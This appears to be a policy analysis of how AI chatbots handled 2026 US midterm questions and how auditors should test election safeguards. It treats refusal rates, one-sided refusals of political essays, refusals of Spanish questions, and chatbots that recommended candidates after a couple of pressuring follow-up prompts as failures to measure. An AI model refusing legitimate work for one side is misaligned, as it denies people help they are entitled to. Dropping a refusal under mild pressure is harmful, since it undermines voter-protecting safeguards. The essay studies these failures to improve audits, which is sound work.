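In the test, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. The top three are too close to rank with any confidence, particularly as Anthropic, which makes Claude, designed the test, though it is somewhat reassuring that Claude didn't come first.

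Anthropic and OpenAI both treat refusals to discuss political topics as a fault, but a model can refuse less often than another and be more biased. Suppose a test has 100 pairs of requests, and each pair asks for the same essay from a liberal and a conservative position. One model refuses both essays in ten pairs, so it refuses 20 of 200 requests, or 10%. A second model refuses only the conservative essay in ten pairs. It is the only biased model of the two, but its refusal rate is lower, at 5%.

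Comparing the two answers in each pair would catch this. Anthropic makes such comparisons, and a model scores poorly if it defends one position at length and gives the other a single sentence. Developers should also report refusals separately for each side. Otherwise, pressure to reduce total refusals could weaken the one most worth keeping, the refusal to tell people whom to vote for.

In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Lawler (2026) on 7 July, Representatives Mike Lawler, a Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, urged four federal agencies to prepare for AI threats to the midterms. They wanted the agencies to ask developers how they test for political bias and misinformation. They also cited research in which more than a third of chatbots' answers to voters were harmful or incomplete and 13% were biased. Those figures come from a test in early 2024, so they are a poor guide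 to the chatbots people used in 2026.

The letter asks for information, not changes to any answer. But one of the four agencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, was a defendant in *Murthy*. A developer that changed its chatbot's answers after a call from that agency could expect the same accusation the platforms faced.

The pressure comes from both parties. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, wrote to technology companies in March 2026 to recommend measures against deceptive election content. Democrats have since won both houses of Congress, and Newton (2026), in *The AI backlash needs a plan*, asks whether they can rein in AI companies without repeating their mistakes with social media. A developer that drops a safeguard to please one majority may soon have to justify that decision to the next. Outside pressure can also be useful, as when election officials persuaded X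 to direct Grok's users to Vote.gov.

### Which safeguards are most likely to go

The platforms' record suggests that measures are most exposed to political pressure when they require a company to declare a politician's claim false. YouTube and Meta gave up such measures but kept their rules on voting logistics, which protect both parties' voters and which few people attack as censorship. For a chatbot, the equivalent measures are firmly correcting claims of election fraud and ranking some news outlets above others, while providing official registration data should be much safer.

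Measures with a built-in expiry date are also easy to drop. OpenAI promised in May to refuse political ads "this cycle", and in October it said it was still doing so. It sells other advertising on ChatGPT, so political ads would bring in money. It could end the ban without announcing a reversal, by not renewing the promise for 2028.

Published rules would make such changes easier to see. A developer could state which events start and end each measure, what evidence it requires before calling a claim false, and when and why it last changed the rule. The European guidelines partly provide for this by asking platforms to review their measures after each election and publish a version of the review. They also recommend testing generative AI models before elections and marking synthetic media. But they apply to a chatbot only if it is part of a service the Commission has designated as very large,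 or if the Commission designates the chatbot itself. A company may depart from them if it can show its own measures work as well.

Publishing a rule won't stop a company from abandoning it, and YouTube and Meta both dropped rules they had made public. But because Meta announced its decision, members of Congress could object and researchers knew when to start measuring. By contrast, Facebook never published the scores it used to boost trusted news outlets in 2020, and users had no way to notice when the boost ended. Changes to a chatbot can be even harder to spot, since each user sees only the answers it gives them.

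Openness about a rule helps people evade it. If OpenAI published the exact wording that triggers its cartoon filter, someone could within minutes reword a request to avoid it. A developer can keep such details private and still publish the rule's purpose, its start and end dates, and how often it affects requests from each political side.

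## Testing whether the safeguards work

In 2026, outside testers reported failure rates from 0% to 90% for chatbots' answers about the US midterms. The chatbots differed from one another and changed during the year, but much of the spread comes from which questions the testers asked and what they counted as a failure. Auditors have to decide both before they start testing.

### Choose the questions and places

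Besides their leading questions about fraud, de la Fuente and colleagues asked ordinary ones, such as "Can I vote by mail in Colorado?" They wrote 15 for each of ten states after consulting current and former election officials. Seven covered the same topics in every state, and the other eight dealt with the state's own rules. They put each question to six models in two languages, which produced 1,800 answers.

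Dewey Square Group, a consulting firm working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, copied its questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. By late October it had collected 151,872 answers from seven AI products about 63 close races, according to *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026). Autocomplete shows what people type into a search box, but they may write differently to a chatbot.

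Real conversations are a better guide when researchers can get them. Jonathan Nagler of New York University studied questions people asked Grok and conversations ChatGPT users donated. Between 5% and 18% of the queries were political, and Bode and Groome report that people asked for facts much more often than for judgements.

An audit should also test the same rule with both direct and broader questions, because voters who have never heard of the rule can ask only the broader ones. Utah asks people who vote by mail for a four-digit identification number, but officials can still count a ballot without it by checking the signature. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers explained the signature check. Of 36 answers to broader questions about voting by mail, nine mentioned the number, and only four of those explained the check.

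De la Fuente and colleagues chose their states partly because of their recent rule changes, lawsuits and past controversies. This choice helps find faults but gives a poor estimate of the national error rate. A developer needs a random sample of places to estimate the rate and a deliberately difficult set to find faults, and should report the two sets of results separately.

### Agree on the right answers first

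An answer key keeps graders from accepting a reply just because it sounds confident. De la Fuente and colleagues wrote one for each ordinary question, using official websites and reports of recent lawsuits and legislation. Each key included the deadlines and exceptions a voter would need.

Two of their questions show how a carelessly prepared answer key could be wrong. A court ruled in 2025 that a missing or incorrect date on the envelope can't by itself disqualify a Pennsylvania mail ballot, but all six models gave the old rule in at least one language. In Arizona, voters have five calendar days after the 2026 election to fix a signature that doesn't match, but every model except Gemini gave the earlier limit of five business days. An auditor who relied on an outdated official page could have marked the old rules correct. Someone from the office that applies each rule should therefore check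 the key shortly before the test.

Officials can also help with grading. In January 2024, the AI Democracy Projects asked more than 40 election officials and AI experts to assess 130 answers from five models. Angwin, Nelson and Palta (2024), in *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, report that for 51% of the answers, most of the rating team judged the answer inaccurate, while for 63%, at least one expert objected. The models are obsolete, so these rates are only of historical interest, but the gap between the two rates shows that even experts disagree about errors when they check the facts as they go.

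### Test the product voters use

Auditors often send questions through an API, the connection that software developers use to build products on a model. This lets a program collect thousands of answers, but the API may not include the instructions, filters and banners that the company adds to its consumer app. De la Fuente and colleagues used APIs for five of their six models, and Dewey Square used one for part of its study.

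Companies regularly object to testing models through APIs. Meta called the 2024 results "meaningless" because the public used a different product, which it said directed users to official resources for most of the same questions. Angwin and colleagues replied that voters also encounter models through other companies' apps, which are built on APIs.

Anthropic made a similar objection to the Dewey Square study, saying some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises an NPR story, Innovating for the Public Good said it had compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar.

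Anthropic is right that the difference between the API and the app can matter. In 2024, Google's and Microsoft's chatbots had election filters that were missing from the versions supplied to developers. But Claude gave registration deadlines for one Michigan district that were later than the real ones, and a missing banner can't explain that error. To settle the dispute, auditors could send the same few hundred questions through the API and the app on the same day, then have graders compare the answers without knowing which was which.

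Auditors should also test the free version. De la Fuente and colleagues found that models that cost more per answer tended to give more complete answers, and concluded that voters without subscriptions are more likely to get poor guidance. Their data don't establish this, because they tested the default models available to people who don't pay, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was the most accurate and the most expensive to run.

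### Repeat and vary the questions

De la Fuente and colleagues asked each question once per model and language. One answer per question is enough to estimate average accuracy, but not to tell whether a model makes a particular mistake always or only occasionally. If a chatbot gives the wrong deadline one time in ten, asking once will probably miss the error, while asking 20 times has an 88% chance of catching it at least once.

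Asking a model the same question many times is cheap, at least through an API. GPT-5.5 cost about 17.5 cents per answer, so asking it all 150 English questions 20 times would cost around $525. Paying people to grade the 3,000 answers would cost much more, but an auditor can reduce that work by using software to group identical answers and having people read the ones that differ.

The audit also needs repeating, because models and election rules change. The largest example is *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025). The study put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models and collected over 16 million responses, according to Zhao (2025) in *How AIs responded to the 2024 U.S. presidential election*. The answers shifted with model updates and events in the campaign. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political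 Information*, argue for continuous monitoring. A developer with fewer resources could test before the primaries, before the first registration deadline and again in the last weeks of voting.

In the test by de la Fuente and colleagues, 71% of English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of Spanish ones. For the question "Can I vote by mail?", the gap was 35 percentage points. Most of the overall gap came from omissions. The share of answers that were outdated or wrong was 12% in English and 18% in Spanish, so an audit that checked only the facts each answer stated would have missed most of the problem.

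Other auditors found similar gaps. In the Dewey Square study, 32% of Spanish voting questions produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. Kevin Greene of Princeton University also found that answers were less accurate in Spanish than in English or Chinese. One possible reason is that chatbots rely on English-language sources. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) found that six chatbots often did so when asked about the news in other languages. An auditor should therefore have native speakers check that answers use the terms voters will see on local forms.

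Testing follow-up questions is just as important. Chatbots that declined to recommend candidates to NPR often recommended one after a couple more prompts, including a claim that the user was in a hurry. OpenAI objected that NPR was trying to elicit a particular response and that most people don't use ChatGPT this way. The objection is a good reason not to treat the result as a measure of how often voters receive recommendations, but it doesn't excuse refusals that fail under such mild pressure.

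### Grade errors by the harm they could do

Wrong answers range from minor flaws to errors that could keep a person from voting. De la Fuente and colleagues separated outdated and inaccurate answers from incomplete ones, which they defined as basically correct but missing something a voter might need to succeed. Software first compared each answer with the answer key, then seven analysts graded the answers and rechecked a sample of 300.

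The categories are useful, but they don't fully measure harm. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave Election Day as 4 November instead of 3 November, which could lead someone to miss the vote. An inaccurate detail unrelated to the question receives the same grade. Dewey Square handled this better in its October sample by reporting that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate and, separately, that 5.9% could mislead a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step.

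A developer should report both figures, along with the share of incomplete answers and refusals. Otherwise, a chatbot could improve its accuracy score by answering less.

AI graders make large audits affordable, but the graders need testing too. Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates AI systems, used them to grade 12,542 answers from four chatbots. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports that it adjusted the graders until they agreed with a bipartisan group of experts 86% of the time. That figure doesn't separate false alarms from misses, or show which kinds of failure the graders and experts disagreed about. If the graders had found factual errors in 14% of error-free answers, they could hardly have reported errors in only 9% of ChatGPT's answers. Many of the disagreements must therefore have been about something else, perhaps errors the graders missed or judgements about political bias.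 Forum AI could settle this by publishing false alarms and misses separately for each kind of failure.

### Publish the data

When an auditor publishes its questions, the answers and the grades, a company can check whether the auditor made a mistake. Angwin and colleagues put their full dataset online, and de la Fuente and colleagues offer theirs to researchers on request. When Forum AI published its results, Anthropic asked to see the underlying data, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). The other three companies didn't comment.

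Publishing the test questions lets a company correct its chatbot's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. An auditor can guard against this by keeping a third of the questions secret until the next round. If the chatbot then improves much more on the published questions than on the secret ones, the company has probably fixed only individual answers.

### Why the published rates differ

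The 2026 audits measured such different things that their headline rates shouldn't be ranked together. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) describes one of the audits in the table, a Washington Post test of 3,000 AI-written voter guides. Given an exact address, the chatbots failed to find the congressional district 48% of the time and got 22% of the rest wrong, so they were right about 41% of the time.

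| Audit | Questions | What counts as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| States United, January–February | Basic voting questions and candidate lists | A false factual claim | 0% |
| Greene, in Bode and Groome | Voting procedures and eligibility | An inaccurate answer | About 5–8% |
| Dewey Square, October | Voting logistics | Outdated or inaccurate information | 13.9% |
| De la Fuente and colleagues, June | Ordinary voting questions, in English | Outdated, inaccurate or incomplete information | 29% |
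| Forum AI, published in May | Elections and related news | A factual error | 36% |
| Washington Post, October | A voter's congressional district | No district or the wrong one | About 59% |
| Forum AI, published in May | Elections and related news | A factual error, partisan lean or state-controlled foreign source | 90% |

Much of the range comes from how each study defines a flawed answer. If we leave out incomplete answers, the 29% from de la Fuente and colleagues falls to 12%, close to Dewey Square's 13.9%. Forum AI's 90% falls to 36% if we count only factual errors, so 60% of the answers it called flawed had no factual errors. Some of the other failures are serious, but a reader who sees "90%" may wrongly assume that nearly every answer gave voters false information.

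The types of questions in a test also matter. Forum AI asked about subjects well beyond voting procedures, such as public opinion, the economy and Iran. In one answer, Claude credited two quotations from Adelita Grijalva to a congressman who had died months earlier, which is a real error but wouldn't stop anyone from voting.

The timing of the tests makes it hard to judge the newest safeguards. De la Fuente and colleagues tested in June and warn that their results may not fully reflect the work OpenAI and Anthropic were doing with Democracy Works. Dewey Square tested in October, but OpenAI didn't announce until October 20 that official voting data was live in ChatGPT. Asking the same questions just before and just after OpenAI added that data would have been the simplest way to measure its effect.

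An average across chatbots can also misrepresent what voters see. On voting questions, Dewey Square found outdated or wrong information in about one in three answers from Claude, one in four from Copilot and one in ten from ChatGPT. The simple average is 23%. But if eight in ten voters used ChatGPT, one used Copilot and one used Claude, only about 14% would get a bad answer. These shares are invented, but an auditor could replace them with survey data.

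ChatGPT was much more accurate than Claude in the studies by Dewey Square, Forum AI, and de la Fuente and colleagues. The testers used different questions and grading methods, so their agreement on this comparison deserves more weight than any single error rate.

Anthropic's 600-prompt test measured whether Claude refused harmful requests and helped with legitimate ones, so its results aren't comparable with those of these audits. A model could get a perfect score and still give voters the wrong deadline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 99.8% on Anthropic's test, but de la Fuente and colleagues found that the same model gave accurate and complete answers to only 64% of their ordinary English questions.

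Anthropic's separate test of whether Claude searches the web is more closely related to accuracy. Claude didn't search on 5% to 8% of midterm questions, which could matter a lot because only a third of answers that cited no sources were complete in the study by de la Fuente and colleagues. But searching doesn't guarantee a correct answer, so a developer should publish an accuracy score as well.

### How much a small sample can prove

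A result of zero errors doesn't mean that the true error rate is zero. If each answer has the same chance p of being wrong, and the answers are independent, the chance of getting n correct answers in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The usual upper limit, at 95% confidence, is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. It is approximately

p = 3 ÷ n

States United found no errors in 402 answers, which suggests a true error rate below about 0.75%. Excluding the 79 or more answers that only listed links raises that upper limit to at least 0.9%.

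The questions also repeated. By the description of the study's method, the 402 answers came from about 32 combinations of question and state. If ChatGPT knows the date of Michigan's primary, ten correct answers to that question are much weaker evidence than correct answers to ten different questions. We can adjust for this by dividing the number of answers by

1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the average number of answers per question. The value of r measures how closely answers to the same question agree, from 0 for no more than chance to 1 for always.

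| Assumption | Effective number of answers | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 402 answers are independent | 402 | 0.7% |
| Without the 79 link lists | 323 | 0.9% |
| Repeated answers partly agree (r = 0.3) | 87 | 3.4% |
| Repeated answers always agree (r = 1) | 32 | 8.9% |

The 0.3 is a guess, because States United didn't report how often repeated answers agreed. Even so, the result does not rule out an error rate of several per cent on other questions of the same kind. An auditor who wants a precise overall rate should spend most of the budget on different questions and repeat each one only a few times.

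The same caution applies to high scores. GPT-5.5 answered 134 of the 150 English questions from de la Fuente and colleagues accurately and completely, or 89.3% (95% interval about 83% to 93%). Gemini scored 84% (about 77% to 89%), so the test doesn't firmly establish which was better. Both were clearly ahead of Grok, which came third with 66%.

These intervals account only for chance variation in which questions the auditors asked and how the models answered, not for mistakes in the answer key, differences between the API and the app, or the choice of unusually difficult states.

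### Measure the effect on voters

None of these audits can show what voters did with the answers. About 3% of US adults, or roughly 8 million people, used chatbots to ask about registration, polling places or voting by mail. If each received one answer and 5.9% of the answers were misleading, about 470,000 people would have received one that could keep them from voting. But some would have checked the answer, ignored it or already voted, so the share who missed the election because of it could be large or tiny.

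Experiments can test whether safeguards work. For their BallotBot trial, Ash and colleagues surveyed California voters in three waves around election day. UChicago News' *Could AI help us be more thoughtful voters?* describes an ongoing study that compares three styles of chatbot conversation with no chatbot. Both experiments test a whole chatbot among recruited participants. To find out whether one safeguard works in everyday use, a developer needs a randomised holdout, which withholds the safeguard from a random group of users.

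Suppose OpenAI wants to know whether a voting link helps people who already see the correct deadline in ChatGPT's answer. It could show the link to only half of them, and everyone would still get the correct deadline. A developer shouldn't withhold an accurate deadline to see who misses it, but it can compare two reasonable ways of presenting the deadline or introduce a new feature in randomly chosen states first.

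The number of people needed depends on the outcome. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two equal groups, a useful approximation is

people per group = 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

where p is the share who would vote, or know the right answer, without the safeguard. If half would vote anyway, detecting a two-point rise in turnout takes about 10,000 people per group. Detecting a rise of 0.39 points, the effect of Facebook's 2010 message with friends' faces, takes about 263,000.

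Those are people whose voting records the researchers can find, and there may be far fewer of them than people in the experiment. In the Facebook trial, the researchers checked records for only about a tenth of users, which would leave around 63,000 people in each of the two smaller groups. This explains why such a large experiment couldn't rule out a half-point effect for the plain message.

Knowledge is easier to measure than turnout. A developer could follow up with a random sample of users the next day and ask them when their registration deadline is. About 1,000 answers per group would be enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 85% in the share who answer correctly. The developer should also ask users whether they have registered, since someone can know the deadline and still miss it.

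Matching chatbot users to voting records would raise privacy concerns, because the developer would learn who voted and might link that to their conversations. An independent research group could do the matching with users' consent and give the developer only the totals. The researchers should publish their plan before the election and commit to releasing the result even if the safeguard has no effect.

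### What closed data costs researchers

Outsiders can test a chatbot's answers, but they need the company's cooperation to run a holdout, which withholds a safeguard from some users to measure its effect. Depending on such cooperation has limited social media research. For example, researchers couldn't identify which of Meta's 2020 emergency measures had reduced false posts, partly because Meta withheld details of the measures.

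Platforms have since restricted access to their data in other ways. Twitter ended free access to its main research tools in 2023. Meta shut down CrowdTangle, which researchers and journalists used to follow public posts, in August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election. Researchers had to apply for access to its replacement. These changes made it harder and more expensive to repeat studies such as the one that followed Trump's blocked messages from Twitter to other platforms. Some data is permanently lost because researchers can't collect posts after users or platforms delete them.

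Chatbots are even harder to study from outside because their conversations were never public. Even collecting answers to test questions can be difficult. Meta offered no API comparable to those for the other five models, so de la Fuente and colleagues typed their questions into its chatbot by hand and used a VPN to appear to be in each state. They warn that Meta's results aren't directly comparable with the rest.

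Developers could solve part of this problem without releasing private conversations. They could give approved researchers access to a version that returns the same answers, banners and refusals as the consumer app. They could also publish weekly counts of election questions by state and language, and the share that triggered each safeguard. For studies of real use, they could make it easy for users to donate their conversations.

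All of this is currently voluntary. De la Fuente and colleagues point out that state laws and bills on advanced AI focus on catastrophic risks, such as mass casualties. They want policymakers to encourage access for research on elections as well. Access should begin well before voting starts, so that researchers can record how a chatbot behaves before its developer switches on a new safeguard.
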